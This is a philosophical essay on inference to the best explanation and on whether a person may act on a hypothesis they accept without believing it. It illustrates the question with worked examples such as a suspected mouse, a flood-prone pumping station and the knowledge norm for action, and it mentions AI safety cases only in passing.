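# Acting on the Best Explanation Without Believing It

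## What is inference to the best explanation, and what question does it raise about action?

Inference to the best explanation is reasoning from evidence to the hypothesis that would explain it better than any available rival. The standard example comes from the philosopher of science Bas van Fraassen, who in 1980 imagined hearing scratching in the wall and little feet at midnight, noticing that the cheese was gone, and concluding that there was a mouse. The philosopher Gregory Dawes begins with the same example in *Belief is Not the Issue*. He points out that each clue could have another explanation, and that a single alternative might even explain them all. A mouse still seems the best explanation because it is the simplest and most plausible.

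Nobody in the example has seen a mouse, but the householder must still decide whether to move the food into tins, pay a pest controller, or put down poison where the dog might find it. Philosophers have mostly argued about whether the householder should believe there is a mouse. It is a separate question whether the householder may treat the mouse's presence as a fact when deciding what to do, and answering one question need not settle the other.

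### The form of the inference

The modern name "inference to the best explanation" comes from a 1965 paper by the philosopher Gilbert Harman, whose definition Cabrera quotes in full in *Inference to the Best Explanation*. A person infers that a hypothesis is true from the fact that it would explain the evidence. Usually several hypotheses would do so, so the inference isn't warranted until the person can reject the others. Harman's premise is therefore that one hypothesis would explain the evidence better than any other, and the conclusion is "that the given hypothesis is true".

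In 1965, Harman mainly wanted to reinterpret enumerative induction, the step from "all observed ravens are black" to "all ravens are black", according to *Harman and Inference to the Best Explanation*, a chapter on the paper's influence. That aim was narrower than the paper's later fame suggests. Harman held that the step is sound when the generalization best explains the observations. Harman wrote two sentences on what makes one hypothesis better than another, and listed whether it is simpler, is more plausible, explains more and is less ad hoc (less obviously patched to fit the data).

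The same chapter distinguishes how people reach a conclusion from whether it is warranted. Someone who sees footprints on a beach thinks "a person walked here" and probably never considers cows in sandals. The householder may likewise infer that there is a mouse without considering other explanations. Harman's requirement that the reasoner reject rivals concerns when such an inference is warranted, not what the reasoner thinks about. A rival that remains plausible is a defeater, that is, a reason to doubt the conclusion.

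Peter Lipton, who wrote a book-length defense of inference to the best explanation, thought the name slightly inaccurate. Scientists sometimes decline to infer any of the hypotheses they are considering, and sometimes infer two at once because the two are compatible. So Lipton (2000), in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, restated the rule as inferring the best of the available competing explanations, and only if it is "sufficiently good". Lipton also asked what "best" means. It could mean likeliest, but then the rule is to infer whatever is most likely to be true, which doesn't help someone trying to work out what that is. Lipton preferred "loveliest", meaning the explanation that would provide the most understanding if it were correct. The likeliest explanation may not be the loveliest. For example, it is very likely correct that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormative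 power", but this explains almost nothing.

Lipton's central claim is that people use loveliness as a guide to likeliness. Lipton's candidates for the explanatory virtues, the features that make an explanation lovely, are scope, precision, mechanism, unification and simplicity. The mouse hypothesis does well on most of them because one animal accounts for the noise in the wall, the footsteps and the cheese, and everyone knows roughly how a mouse would produce all three. Lipton admitted that it is unclear why the hypothesis offering the deepest understanding should also be the most likely to be correct.

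Several authors write the inference out in steps, and Cabrera collects their versions. With Lipton's proviso added as a fourth premise, the inference runs as follows, where E stands for the evidence and H for the hypothesis:

1. E is a fact, or a set of facts, in need of explanation.
2. H would, if true, explain E.
3. No available rival would explain E as well as H does.
4. H is a good enough explanation of E.
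5. Therefore, H.

The first premise assumes that the facts need an explanation, and people can disagree about that. Cabrera mentions Evelyn Adams, who won the New Jersey lottery in 1985 and again in 1986. Some people feel that the double win must have an explanation, while others call it a coincidence that needs none. Similarly, if the scratching and the missing cheese had nothing to do with each other, the mouse hypothesis would gain no support from connecting them.

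The evidence can also be uncertain. Dellsén (2024), in *Inferring to the Best Explanation from Uncertain Evidence*, alters the mouse story so that the householder can't be sure whether they ate the cheese themselves. A squirrel outside the house might explain the scratching and pattering better than a mouse would. The mouse is then the best explanation of all the evidence, but the squirrel is the best explanation of the part that is certain. Dellsén proposes inferring only what both hypotheses imply, which is that there is a rodent in or near the house. That seems right as reasoning, but it leaves the householder unsure whether to set a mousetrap in the kitchen, which wouldn't help with a squirrel outside.

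### Four readings of the conclusion

Line 5 is where authors part ways. Applied to the mouse, "Therefore, H" could mean any of these:

- There is a mouse in the house.
- There is probably a mouse in the house.
- The mouse hypothesis is worth testing.
- The householder may use "there is a mouse in the house" as a premise in deciding what to do.

Harman's definition and a 2002 version by the philosopher William Lycan both give the first reading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) treats this reading as the textbook version and calls it defective. It draws an absolute conclusion, that a hypothesis is true, from the comparative premise that the hypothesis explains the evidence better than the others someone thought of.

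Many authors therefore retreat to the second reading. Cabrera cites a 1994 schema by Josephson and Josephson that ends with "H is probably true". But "probably" can mean less than it seems to. Stathis Psillos, who endorses that schema, uses the word only to signal that the premises do not guarantee the conclusion, and he does not rely on any particular theory of probability. A hypothesis can also be the best available without being probable in the ordinary sense. Suppose the householder gives the mouse a probability of 0.4, a squirrel 0.3, a rat 0.2 and everything else 0.1. The mouse is the most probable explanation, but there is still a 0.6 probability that it is wrong.

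The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a rule from Theo Kuipers that is more cautious than these two readings. Kuipers matches a comparative premise with a comparative conclusion, that the best explanation is closer to the truth than its rivals are. This avoids the mismatch, but it may not help the householder much in deciding what to do. If the animal is in fact a rat, "mouse" is presumably closer to the truth than "burglar", but mousetraps are still the wrong traps to buy.

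The third reading belongs to Charles Sanders Peirce, the American philosopher who coined the word "abduction". Peirce's abduction gives a reason to suspect that a hypothesis is true without ranking its rivals, whereas Harman's inference ranks the rivals and concludes that the best one is true. Many authors use "abduction" and "inference to the best explanation" interchangeably, partly because both start from a puzzling fact and arrive at something that would explain it, and partly because Peirce's account changed over several decades. On Peirce's reading, the householder can have as much reason to suspect a squirrel as a mouse. Sprinkling flour on the kitchen floor overnight and looking for tracks would be a sensible response to either suspicion.

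Dawes defends the fourth reading. Dawes concedes to critics that being the best available explanation does not show that a hypothesis is true, or even probably true, and so changes the conclusion of the inference to "we ought to accept H". By accepting a claim, Dawes means using it as a premise in reasoning, including reasoning about what to do. This "ought" is stronger than the householder needs, because it would be enough for the householder to be permitted to accept H.

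The first two readings are about the house, and the last two are about what someone may or should do. A camera behind the stove would show whether there is a mouse, but not whether the householder was entitled to rely on the mouse hypothesis before the camera was installed.

### Believing, supposing and accepting

Keeping the readings apart takes four terms, which everyday speech tends to run together.

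To believe that there is a mouse is to hold that claim to be true. Dawes uses the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen's description of belief as a disposition to feel that a claim is true when one considers it, whether or not one is willing to act or reason accordingly.

A credence is a degree of confidence, expressed as a probability from 0 to 1. The householder above had a credence of 0.4 in the mouse explanation, and most people would hesitate to call that a belief.

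Supposing that there is a mouse means assuming it to see what follows, without committing to act on it. Even someone convinced that there is no mouse can reason, "Suppose it's a mouse; then there should be droppings behind the stove."

A person accepts that there is a mouse when they use the claim as a premise in reasoning and deciding, whether or not they believe it. A householder who finds it hard to believe that a mouse could get into a new apartment might still accept that one has, and look for the hole. Philosophers disagree about the aim of acceptance and how far it has to extend.

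Most accounts of the inference omit acceptance in this sense. Lipton's encyclopedia article, also titled *Inference to the Best Explanation* (1996, 2005), begins by describing inductive inference as acquiring a belief on inconclusive evidence. If the inference can produce only belief, a person who stops short of believing the explanation has only a credence to act on.

### Acting on a hypothesis and acting on its chance

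People act on explanations they have not yet confirmed. Lipton's main historical case is Ignaz Semmelweis, a nineteenth-century doctor who investigated childbed fever, an often fatal disease of women who had given birth in the hospital. Almost all the cases came from one of its two maternity wards. That contrast ruled out explanations such as an epidemic in the surrounding districts, which would have affected both wards alike. Medical students went straight from performing autopsies to examining women in the affected ward, but did not examine women in the other. Semmelweis inferred that the students were carrying an infection and had them disinfect their hands. The women in that ward then stopped contracting the fever.

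The order to disinfect was both a test of the hypothesis and an action based on it. But we cannot tell from the case what kind of premise the action needed. Disinfecting hands takes little effort and the fever killed people, so a modest chance that the hypothesis was right would have justified the order. Semmelweis could have reasoned "the students are carrying the infection, so they must disinfect their hands" or "the students may well be carrying the infection, so they had better disinfect their hands", and given the same order either way.

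The two lines of reasoning sometimes lead to different choices. Suppose a pest controller offers the householder a $40 contract that deals only with mice and a $60 contract that deals with any animal. An animal left alone will do $100 of damage. The householder is sure that some animal is responsible and has a credence of 0.6 that it is a mouse.

If the householder takes "there is a mouse" as a premise, the choice is easy. Both contracts would solve the problem, and the mice-only contract is $20 cheaper.

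If the householder instead weighs the chance of a mouse, the mice-only contract costs $40 plus a 0.4 chance of losing $100, for an expected cost of $80. The other contract costs $60 whatever the animal is, so the householder should buy that one.

The two methods agree when the credence in the mouse is above 0.8, which may be why people rarely notice the difference in ordinary life. Below 0.8 they conflict. Someone who uses the mouse as a premise leaves the squirrel and the rat out of the calculation, which makes planning simpler but means the plan doesn't allow for the premise being false.

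Almost everyone would accept that it can be reasonable to act on a chance. People buy fire insurance without believing that their house will burn down. Acting on the chance that an explanation is true requires a premise about how likely it is, and ranking explanations does not by itself supply that probability. Now suppose that H is the best available explanation of some evidence, and a good one, but a person does not believe H. The harder question is whether that person may use H itself, rather than the chance that H is true, as a premise in deciding what to do.

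A safety case is a written argument that an AI system is safe enough for a stated use. Someone who receives one may be in the householder's position, with far more at risk. They may judge that the system's safety best explains the test results, not quite believe that the system is safe, and still have to decide whether to let people use it.

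## What is it to accept a claim without believing it?

A householder with a credence of only 0.6 in the mouse can still set mousetraps, look for a hole in the baseboard and buy the contract that covers only mice. Someone convinced that there was a mouse would do the same, and an onlooker couldn't tell the two apart. To say how they differ, it helps to start from what belief normally does. Alston, in *Belief, Acceptance, and Religious Faith*, lists what a person who believes a claim tends to do:

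- say yes when someone asks whether it is true
- feel, on considering the question, that it is so
- believe whatever seems to follow from it
- use it as a premise in reasoning
- be surprised to learn that it is false
- act in ways that would make sense if it were true

A person who accepts the claim without believing it has nearly all the same tendencies as someone who believes it. But they don't feel that the claim is true, and they accept its consequences rather than believing them.

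Alston's example is the captain of a football defense, who has to guess the next play. From what the captain knows of the opposing quarterback and coach, a run up the middle by the fullback seems most likely. Nobody can predict a quarterback well enough to feel sure, but the captain reasons from that guess when lining up the defense. Much like the householder, the captain has picked the best supported of several possibilities and must act before finding out whether it is right.

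### A policy about premises

Alston took the distinction mainly from Cohen's *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992). For Cohen, believing a claim is just being disposed to feel that it is true. Accepting a claim is having a policy of using it as a premise when deciding what to do or think, at least in some contexts, even if it doesn't feel true.

Dellsén, in *Deductive Cogency, Understanding, and Acceptance*, compares accepting a claim to adopting a policy, such as exercising three times a week, which people can do at will. Nobody can decide to believe something in that way. But Alston points out that the captain in his example could not have accepted that the quarterback would run the ball in the wrong direction. A person can choose among the hypotheses they take seriously, and can often choose to wait, but cannot accept just any claim.

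The usual example is a defense lawyer who believes, on the evidence, that the client is guilty. For professional reasons, the lawyer accepts that the client is innocent and builds the case on that. Dellsén points out that the lawyer need not have accepted this when deciding whether to take the case. Soter says in *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief* that the lawyer need not accept it at brunch with friends either, though the lawyer's belief is the same in all these situations.

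Unlike the football captain, who is only unsure, the lawyer thinks the accepted claim is false. Philosophers disagree about whether someone can accept a claim while thinking it false. Soter allows this, but notes that the philosopher Renée Jorgensen uses "accept" for a way of taking a claim for granted that rules out thinking it false. The householder needs only to accept a claim without believing it, because a credence of 0.6 is neither belief nor disbelief.

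Cohen (1991) also applied the distinction to juries, arguing in *Should a Jury Say What It Believes or What It Accepts?* that a jury should say what it accepts. When a judge tells jurors to disregard a piece of evidence, they can leave it out of their reasoning, but they can't make themselves stop finding it persuasive. As a result, according to Elgin (2020) in *Replies*, a juror can be justified in believing that the defendant is guilty and still vote in good conscience to acquit, because the admitted evidence was not enough to convict.

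Cohen also held that nobody can accept a set of claims without accepting their consequences, or knowingly accept claims that contradict each other. Belief doesn't work this way if it depends on confidence. Dellsén supposes that believing a claim requires a credence above 0.9, and that someone has a credence of 0.94 in each of two independent claims. The person may believe each claim, but their credence that both are true should be only about 0.88, too low for belief. With twenty such claims, the credence that all are true drops to about 0.29. A person who accepts all twenty still has to plan as if every one were true. So someone who builds one accepted explanation on another can end up relying on a conclusion that is probably false, although no single step looked risky.

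Cohen's strict view has an awkward consequence. A careful historian can believe every claim in a long book and also believe that the book must contain a mistake somewhere. But if the historian has accepted every claim, on Cohen's view it would be irrational to admit in the preface that one of them is probably wrong. Dellsén avoids this by applying the requirement only to the claims a person uses in trying to explain a particular phenomenon. Those claims have to be consistent, and the person must be prepared to accept whatever follows from them.

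### Taking something for granted in one context

Cohen allowed a policy of acceptance to cover all contexts or only some. In *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, Bratman (1992; reprinted in Bratman 1999) focused on acceptance that holds in one context but not another, and on the practical pressures that can make it reasonable. The essay starts from planning. People have limited time and attention, and have to coordinate with others and with their own later selves, so they settle on partial plans and fill in the details as they go. The details have to be consistent with the plan and with whatever the planner treats as fixed. That is normally what the planner believes, but Bratman argued that it need not be.

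Paglieri's *Acceptance as Conditional Disposition* quotes at length Bratman's example of someone planning a construction project. The owner must decide whether to do all the work at once or in two parts, and each subcontractor can give only a range of costs. Suppose the ranges are $20,000 to $30,000 for carpentry, $10,000 to $16,000 for plumbing and $8,000 to $14,000 for wiring, and that the owner has $55,000. Running out of money halfway through would be much worse than finishing in two stages with cash left over. The owner therefore takes it for granted that every job will cost the most it could, for a total of $60,000, and splits the project. If a friend offered a bet on the actual total, the same owner would guess closer to $49,000.

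The owner has accepted a figure that they think is probably wrong. When some errors would be worse than others, there is reason to accept the claim that is safest to plan around, which may not be the best explanation. This matters for anyone who hopes to get from "best explanation" to "premise for action". For the householder, the safest claim might be "some animal is in or near the house", which leads to the more expensive contract.

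Mosterín (2002), in *Acceptance without Belief*, shows how much acceptance can vary with context. An engineer designing a toll bridge doesn't know how much traffic it will carry, and accepts an unrealistically high figure so that the bridge won't collapse. The financial manager knows no more than the engineer, but accepts an unrealistically low figure so that the tolls will cover the costs even in a bad year. Mosterín adds that the engineer and the manager could be the same person. That person could prudently accept each figure for its own purpose, though believing both would be inconsistent.

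In some of Bratman's other cases, people accept a claim mainly for reasons other than caution. In one, a close friend is accused of a terrible crime, and the evidence against him is strong. Out of loyalty, Bratman might take the friend's innocence for granted when planning a dinner party, but he should not do so as a juror. In another, a soldier in a war zone writes in a letter that he doubts he will live through the day. He then plans his tour of the battlefield on the assumption that he'll be alive to carry it out, since he could hardly plan it otherwise.

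Bratman also mentions the need to simplify one's reasoning and the need to cooperate. If the householder lives with someone who suspects a squirrel, the two might agree to proceed as if it were a mouse, just so they don't buy traps for one animal and block the entrances of another. Paglieri doubts that any of this requires a separate attitude of acceptance, since a person's goals and beliefs about what might happen could explain the same behavior.

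Bratman and Cohen also disagree about whether reasoning from a belief counts as acceptance. Cohen says it does, because the claim is serving as a premise. For Bratman, beliefs form a default background to all planning, and acceptance adjusts that background for the occasion, either by adding a claim the person doesn't believe or by setting aside one they do. Soter prefers Bratman's version, arguing that when a belief guides action in the ordinary way, there is nothing further to explain.

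### Accepting theories

For van Fraassen, to accept a scientific theory is to believe that it is "empirically adequate" and to commit oneself to working with it, using its concepts to deal with new phenomena. According to the definition that Paglieri quotes, a theory is empirically adequate if what it says about observable things and events is true, including those that nobody ever observes. The commitment is neither true nor false, though the scientist is confident that events will vindicate it. A physicist can therefore use atomic theory to explain Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a fluid, without believing that atoms exist.

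This is acceptance without full belief, but it doesn't help the householder, because a mouse is observable. As van Fraassen pointed out, to believe that everything observable is as if there were a mouse in the wall is to believe that there is a mouse in the wall. Paglieri makes a similar point about "Barack Obama is a smart man", a claim for which fitting the observable facts is the same as being true. Mosterín objects that van Fraassen asks for too much belief even in science, where people often accept a theory they know fits some of the data poorly because they have nothing better.

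The epistemologist Keith Lehrer linked acceptance more directly to truth. On his definition, to accept a claim is to take it on in order to get at the truth and avoid error about that very claim. A person may believe that a loved one is safe because the thought is comforting, yet not accept it in this sense, because the evidence points the other way. Lehrer's definition also excludes several of the cases above. The defense lawyer doesn't accept that the client is innocent, and the owner of the building project doesn't accept the $60,000 figure, because neither is trying to get the matter right.

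Elgin agrees that acceptance belongs to inquiry but doesn't think an accepted claim has to be true. Elgin defines accepting a claim as being willing and able to use it in inference or action "when one's ends are ...", meaning when one is trying to understand something. This definition allows for what Elgin calls felicitous falsehoods, claims that aren't strictly true but whose inaccuracy doesn't matter for the purpose at hand. One example is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates a gas's pressure, volume, amount and temperature. It treats the molecules as taking up no room and not attracting each other, which isn't true of any real gas. Physicists know this but use the law where the error is too small to matter.

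The philosopher Tamer Nawar suggests replacing such claims with true ones, like "approximately, PV = nRT". Elgin replies that the hedged version may be worth believing but often can't replace the original as a premise. Similarly, the householder's evidence may support only "there is probably a mouse", but "there is a mouse" is much easier to plan with.

But the physicist knows how the gas law is false and can check that the error is harmless in a given calculation. The householder doesn't know whether the mouse hypothesis is false, and the mousetraps will be useless if it is. An unconfirmed explanation might turn out to be an ordinary falsehood rather than a felicitous one. Elgin's argument shows that a claim can deserve acceptance without being true, but it doesn't show that a person may ignore whether the claim is true. Elgin insists that people should know whether they are accepting a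 claim as true or as a felicitous falsehood.

Elgin also gives a reason to doubt Cohen's view that accepting claims means accepting what follows from them. Physicists model the nucleus of an atom as a drop of liquid for some purposes and as something with a rigid shell for others. Each model is useful within its limits, but combining them gives a liquid drop with a rigid shell, which is not useful.

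### How the accounts compare

| Account | Can a person choose it? | Does it vary with context? | Does it come in degrees? | Does it extend to what follows logically? | What is it for? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen | Yes | Yes, though a policy may cover every context | No, it is all or nothing | Yes | Deciding what to do or think |
| Bratman | Yes | Yes | A person takes the claim for granted or doesn't | Not from one context to another | Planning and acting |
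| Van Fraassen | The commitment, yes; the belief, no | No | Yes, if belief does | The belief covers all of a theory's observable consequences | Theories that fit what people can observe |
| Lehrer | More than belief | No, the purpose is always the same | The definition leaves this open | The definition leaves this open | Truth about the claim itself |
| Elgin | Yes | Yes, a falsehood may serve one inquiry and not another | The definition leaves this open | No, not for felicitous falsehoods | Understanding |

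The last column matters most to someone who has to act. Cohen and Bratman let a person accept a claim for reasons unrelated to its truth, such as professional duty or loyalty to a friend. The defense lawyer, for example, can accept almost any client's innocence. Acceptance without belief is therefore easy to find, but the householder learns very little from the mere possibility of accepting the mouse hypothesis. The householder wants to know whether a claim's success in explaining the evidence is a reason to accept it.

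Lehrer and Elgin make it easier to see how being better than the alternatives could be a reason to accept a claim. Elgin holds that people should accept a set of commitments only if no more reasonable set is available. This test is comparative, much like the one in inference to the best explanation. But Lehrer and Elgin are describing what a person should accept in order to understand something or get it right, while the householder is deciding whether to buy mousetraps. The householder needs to accept a claim for a practical purpose, as in Bratman's account, on the comparative grounds Elgin describes. These definitions allow that combination, but none of them shows that it is justified.

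### Supposing and pretending

Bratman says that acceptance is neither mere supposition nor mere pretence. In 1984 the philosopher Robert Stalnaker used "acceptance" more broadly, for treating a claim as true in one way or another, including supposing and believing it. On that usage belief is one kind of acceptance, whereas Engel, in *Believing, Accepting, and Holding True*, describes acceptance as a kind of belief.

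Supposition is easiest to see in a proof by contradiction. A mathematician who wants to show that there is no largest prime number begins, "Suppose there is one", and derives a contradiction. Mosterín calls this accepting the opposite of what one believes. Dellsén's view, that one can explore a claim's consequences without having a policy of relying on it, seems better. The mathematician wouldn't use "there is a largest prime" to decide anything, and drops it once the proof is done. Similarly, the householder who says "suppose it's a mouse" and looks for droppings is only supposing it until they start buying traps.

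Alston tries to distinguish accepting a claim from adopting it as a working assumption. The football captain could make an assumption about the next play, just to have something to go on, without accepting it, because acceptance involves a more positive attitude. This distinction seems to make no difference on the field, since the captain would line up the defense the same way. The difference might show later, if someone asked the captain to defend the prediction or draw further conclusions from it.

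A person who pretends behaves as if a claim were true while relying on something else. Mosterín compares pretence to acting on a stage. Suppose the householder tells a nervous child that the noise is only a mouse, then goes out to buy rat traps. The householder has asserted the mouse hypothesis without accepting it, because the householder decided what to buy on the premise that there is a rat. A defense lawyer who accepts that the client is innocent may look like a pretender too, but does more than speak as if the claim were true. The lawyer also relies on it when planning in private, for instance by looking for the person who did commit the crime.

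### The psychology of acceptance

These definitions describe the role an accepted claim plays, but they don't explain how a person can give it that role while believing something else. Soter offers an explanation she calls the Gating View. On this view, beliefs affect reasoning and action automatically, so to accept something contrary to a belief, a person has to notice where the belief is influencing them, block its usual effects, and redirect their thinking.

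Soter's simplest case is lunch with a friend who is always late. You believe the friend won't be on time, but decide to accept that they will. So you arrive a few minutes early, make no backup plans, and stop yourself from going over the times they were late. Acceptance is much harder for a parent who believes a child is lying about something serious but decides to accept the child's story in general, because the belief could affect almost any decision about the child, and the parent has to notice and stop its influence each time.

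When you block a belief from your reasoning, you still have to choose what to reason from instead. Suppose you believe that Joe stole some money. You might reason as if you had never suspected Joe, treat it as an open question who did it, or accept that Amy did it. The evidence against Joe doesn't determine which of these you should do. Soter (2025), in *Reframing Epistemic Partiality*, imagines a student, Mateo, who has good evidence that a friend, Shelby, cheated on an exam. Mateo might accept only that nobody has shown Shelby to be guilty. This departs less from the evidence than accepting that Shelby is innocent, and it may be all that friendship requires.

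The evidence that people can do this comes from research on emotion. Psychologists have found that hiding a feeling, for example by keeping a straight face after seeing something disgusting, takes effort and makes people worse at other demanding tasks. It blocks some of the feeling's effects but doesn't directly stop the feeling from arising. Soter argues that acceptance uses the same mechanisms on beliefs. The experiments make this plausible, but the participants were hiding emotions, not trying to reason from a claim they didn't believe. Soter also says that simply suppressing an emotion may be an especially poor way to control its effects on reasoning, which are the effects that matter most for acceptance.

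If Soter is right, accepting a claim takes continued effort, like keeping to a diet. A person who has decided to accept a claim may still slip back into acting on what they believe when they are tired or distracted. Someone who never slips could behave exactly as a believer does, but only through deliberate effort that the believer doesn't need.

Soter thinks that people can block the effects of uncertainty just as they can block the effects of belief. A credence of 0.6 in the mouse hypothesis normally leads a person to keep checking and to hedge. To accept the hypothesis, the householder would have to hold back some of that caution, at least while choosing traps. In the 2025 paper, Soter leaves open whether ordinary all-out belief might itself involve blocking the effects of a credence, or whether acceptance is separate.

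Acceptance can also change what a person believes. Soter points out that someone who accepts a claim for a long time is likely to gather and weigh evidence differently, and so may end up with different beliefs without meaning to. A householder who has accepted that there is a mouse will look behind the stove for droppings and may never think to check the attic for a squirrel.

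## Must one know or believe a claim to act on it?

Engineers often plan for floods they don't expect. Suppose an engineer designing a pumping station beside a river puts the chance of a serious flood during the station's lifetime at one in four. She can use the standard design, spend an extra $200,000 to raise the equipment, or spend an extra $350,000 to build on higher ground. A flood would do $2 million of damage to a standard station and $300,000 to one with raised equipment. It wouldn't reach the higher ground.

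| Option | Extra cost if there is a flood | Expected extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Standard design | $2,000,000 | $500,000 |
| Raised equipment | $500,000 | $275,000 |
| Higher ground | $350,000 | $350,000 |

She should build on higher ground if she reasons from "there will be a flood", and raise the equipment if she reasons from "there is a one in four chance of a flood". People would say in both cases that she had planned for a flood, but only the first plan relies on a claim she doesn't believe.

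Some philosophers think she shouldn't reason that way, because people should act only on what they know. Others think that if she did reason that way, she would believe that a flood was coming. Either view is a problem for the householder, who hoped to rely on the mouse hypothesis without knowing or believing it.

### The knowledge norm

On the usual theory of rational choice, people should do whatever has the best expected result given their credences, so knowledge has no special role. In *Knowledge and Action* (2008), Hawthorne and Stanley objected that this isn't how people judge one another. A doctor who uses a needle without knowing that it is safe is negligent, even if the doctor felt very confident and the needle turns out to be fine. A sous-chef told to take a cake out of the oven if it is done shouldn't take it out without knowing whether it is.

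Hawthorne and Stanley also describe a lottery with 10,000 tickets and a first prize of $5,000. Someone offers a ticket holder one cent for their ticket. The holder reasons, "I will lose, so I'll get nothing if I keep the ticket. If I sell it, I'll get a cent. So I should sell it." The conclusion follows, and the first premise is almost certainly true, but the reasoning is absurd because the ticket is worth about 50 cents. Hawthorne and Stanley think the reasoning goes wrong because the holder doesn't know that the ticket will lose. They conclude that people should treat a claim as a reason for acting only if they know it. When the best choice depends on whether the claim is true, Hawthorne and Stanley think that knowing it is also enough.

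If a probability of 0.9999 doesn't entitle the ticket holder to use "I will lose" as a premise, a credence of 0.6 won't entitle the householder to use "there is a mouse". The engineer, at one in four, is even less entitled to use "there will be a flood".

The philosophers Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath had already proposed a related principle: if you know a claim, you should rank your options just as you would if you assumed it was true. The engineer chooses raised equipment, but she would choose higher ground if she assumed there would be a flood. So by this principle, she doesn't know that there will be a flood.

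Hawthorne and Stanley accept this principle but point out that it leaves open whether people may act on claims they don't know. Suppose someone offers the ticket holder $5 for a ticket with an expected return of $2. The holder should sell, but "because I will lose" is still a bad reason. A surgeon may be right to perform a risky operation but wrong to do so on the premise that the patient won't die. Similarly, if the householder's credence that there is a mouse is above 0.8, the premise "there is a mouse" leads to the right contract, but that doesn't show that the householder was entitled to the premise.

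An obvious objection is that people often act reasonably without knowledge. A driver at a fork in the road who can't check a map should turn left if the restaurant is more likely to be on the left. Hawthorne and Stanley agree, but say the driver's reason should be that the restaurant is *more likely* to be on the left. The driver can know that, for instance from asking five people, three of whom pointed left. Hawthorne and Stanley add that someone who thinks rain is likely takes an umbrella on a walk, whereas someone who believes it will rain cancels the walk. In the engineer's case, raising the equipment is like taking the umbrella, and moving to higher ground is like canceling the walk.

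Hawthorne and Stanley say that someone who grabs an umbrella in a hurry, without knowing even that there is a chance of rain, breaks the norm but has a good excuse. They say the same about people who have every reason to think they know something but don't. This position is consistent, but it makes the norm hard to test, since a defender can describe almost any reasonable action without knowledge as an excusable violation.

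The ideal gas law is a harder case because it isn't true, so nobody can know it. A defender of the norm could say that physicists rely instead on a hedged version, which they do know, but Elgin's reply to Nawar applies here too.

*Knowledge, Practical Reasoning and Action* raises a different objection, that the person in such examples may lack not only knowledge but also, say, justified belief. Hawthorne and Stanley anticipated this with the case of Hannah, whose husband Mordechai goes missing in a war. After five years she reasonably concludes that he is dead and remarries. When he returns from captivity, he can still complain that she shouldn't have remarried without knowing. Even if his complaint is fair, it may show only that remarrying requires better evidence than most decisions do. *Must We Act Only on What We Know?* suggests that the norm is controversial mainly because it allows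 nothing short of knowledge to justify acting on a claim.

Weakening the norm from knowledge to justified belief would help Hannah, but not the engineer or the householder, who don't believe the claims they act on. Defending what they do requires a reason to think that a person can properly use a premise without believing it.

### Does acceptance collapse into belief?

The second objection is that one cannot accept a claim without believing it. Dawes quotes *To believe in belief* (de Regt 2006), which defines belief as "a disposition to act". If that is all belief is, accepting a claim is the same as believing it, and an engineer who is disposed to plan as if a flood were coming believes that it is coming.

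Dawes replies that someone can be disposed to act as if a claim were true while only pretending to believe it. But someone who is pretending usually relies on a different assumption in private, and the engineer may assume a flood even when she is working alone. It seems more relevant that she assumes one only for some purposes. She might design a station for a flood and, the same day, refuse an even-money bet on one that a believer would take.

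Dawes can't easily use this reply, because he requires people to use an accepted claim wherever it is relevant. Acceptance in his sense also aims at knowledge, unlike the lawyer's acceptance of a client's innocence. Someone who accepts a claim in this way reasons from it everywhere and hopes it is true, much as a believer would. For Dawes, the remaining difference is that a believer takes the claim to be true, while someone who only accepts it doesn't assume the search for knowledge has succeeded. This difference is real but small, and it would be hard to see in anything the person did.

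D. S. Clarke argued in 1994 that accepting a claim entails believing it. Engel (1998), in *Believing, Holding True, and Accepting*, reports how Clarke treats Bratman's building owner, who budgets for the highest possible costs. Clarke says that the owner accepts and believes a claim about how probable such a cost is, but doesn't accept that the project will cost that much. Similarly, Clarke could say that the engineer accepts only that a flood is likely enough to plan for.

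Andrei Buckareff replied to Clarke in *Acceptance Does Not Entail Belief* (2010). According to Dawes, Buckareff argues that belief aims at truth while acceptance aims at usefulness or success, and that a person's beliefs should fit together while accepted claims need not. The flood case shows why the aim matters. Suppose the engineer accepts that there will be a flood, builds on higher ground, and no flood ever comes. She would have been wrong if she had believed there would be a flood, but she only accepted it, and she may still think her precaution was sensible. This defense is weaker for the householder, who accepted the mouse hypothesis in order to deal with the right animal. If the animal is a squirrel, the hypothesis was useless as well as false.

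Engel agrees that acceptance is a separate attitude but thinks Cohen and Bratman exaggerate its independence from belief. In his example, a person sees heavy clouds, thinks rain is likely but isn't sure, and takes it for granted that it will rain when deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Taking rain for granted would make little sense without some belief that it will rain. If the sky were cloudless and the forecast dry, it would be strange to accept that it will rain, even as a precaution. Engel compares this to the story that Schopenhauer always sat near the door in case of fire.

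Engel even argues that the lawyer's acceptance of the client's innocence depends on belief, since the lawyer needs to accept it because he believes the client is guilty. Engel compares this to Ulysses having himself tied to the mast because he knew how he would react to the sirens. But the belief that explains the lawyer's acceptance is the opposite of the claim he accepts. Engel has shown that people accept things because of what they believe, not that they must believe what they accept. Engel also uses "belief" for any degree of confidence, so the engineer counts as having a partial belief in the flood. If the chance were one in a billion, planning for it would look like Schopenhauer's behavior. Her acceptance therefore depends on her credence, but that doesn't mean she believes there will be a flood.

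### Belief as a habit of reasoning

*Belief, Credence, and Pragmatic Encroachment* (Ross and Schroeder 2011) gives a more careful account of belief. On their account, believing a claim involves being automatically disposed to treat it as true in reasoning, which means weighing options just as you would if you assumed it was true. High stakes can override this disposition. Suppose Sarah has two sandwiches that look the same, one almond butter and one peanut butter, and Hannah tells her that the almond butter one is on the right. If a friend asks for almond butter, Sarah will simply hand over the sandwich on the right. If her guest has a severe peanut allergy, she will stop relying on what Hannah said and serve tuna.

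Ross and Schroeder distinguish treating a claim as true from acting as if it were true. Renzo has to return a DVD within twenty minutes. He can take a $3 express train or a $2 train that has only an even chance of stopping near the store, and he will pay a $5 fine if he is late. There is also a 1 in 10,000 chance that the scanner will reject his ticket and he will have to buy another. He includes that chance in his calculation, gets expected costs of $3.0003 for the express and $4.5002 for the other train, and takes the express. He would have chosen the same train if he had assumed that the ticket would work. So he acts as if it will work but doesn't treat that as true, because he allowed for the possibility that it won't. Behavior alone therefore can't support the collapse objection.

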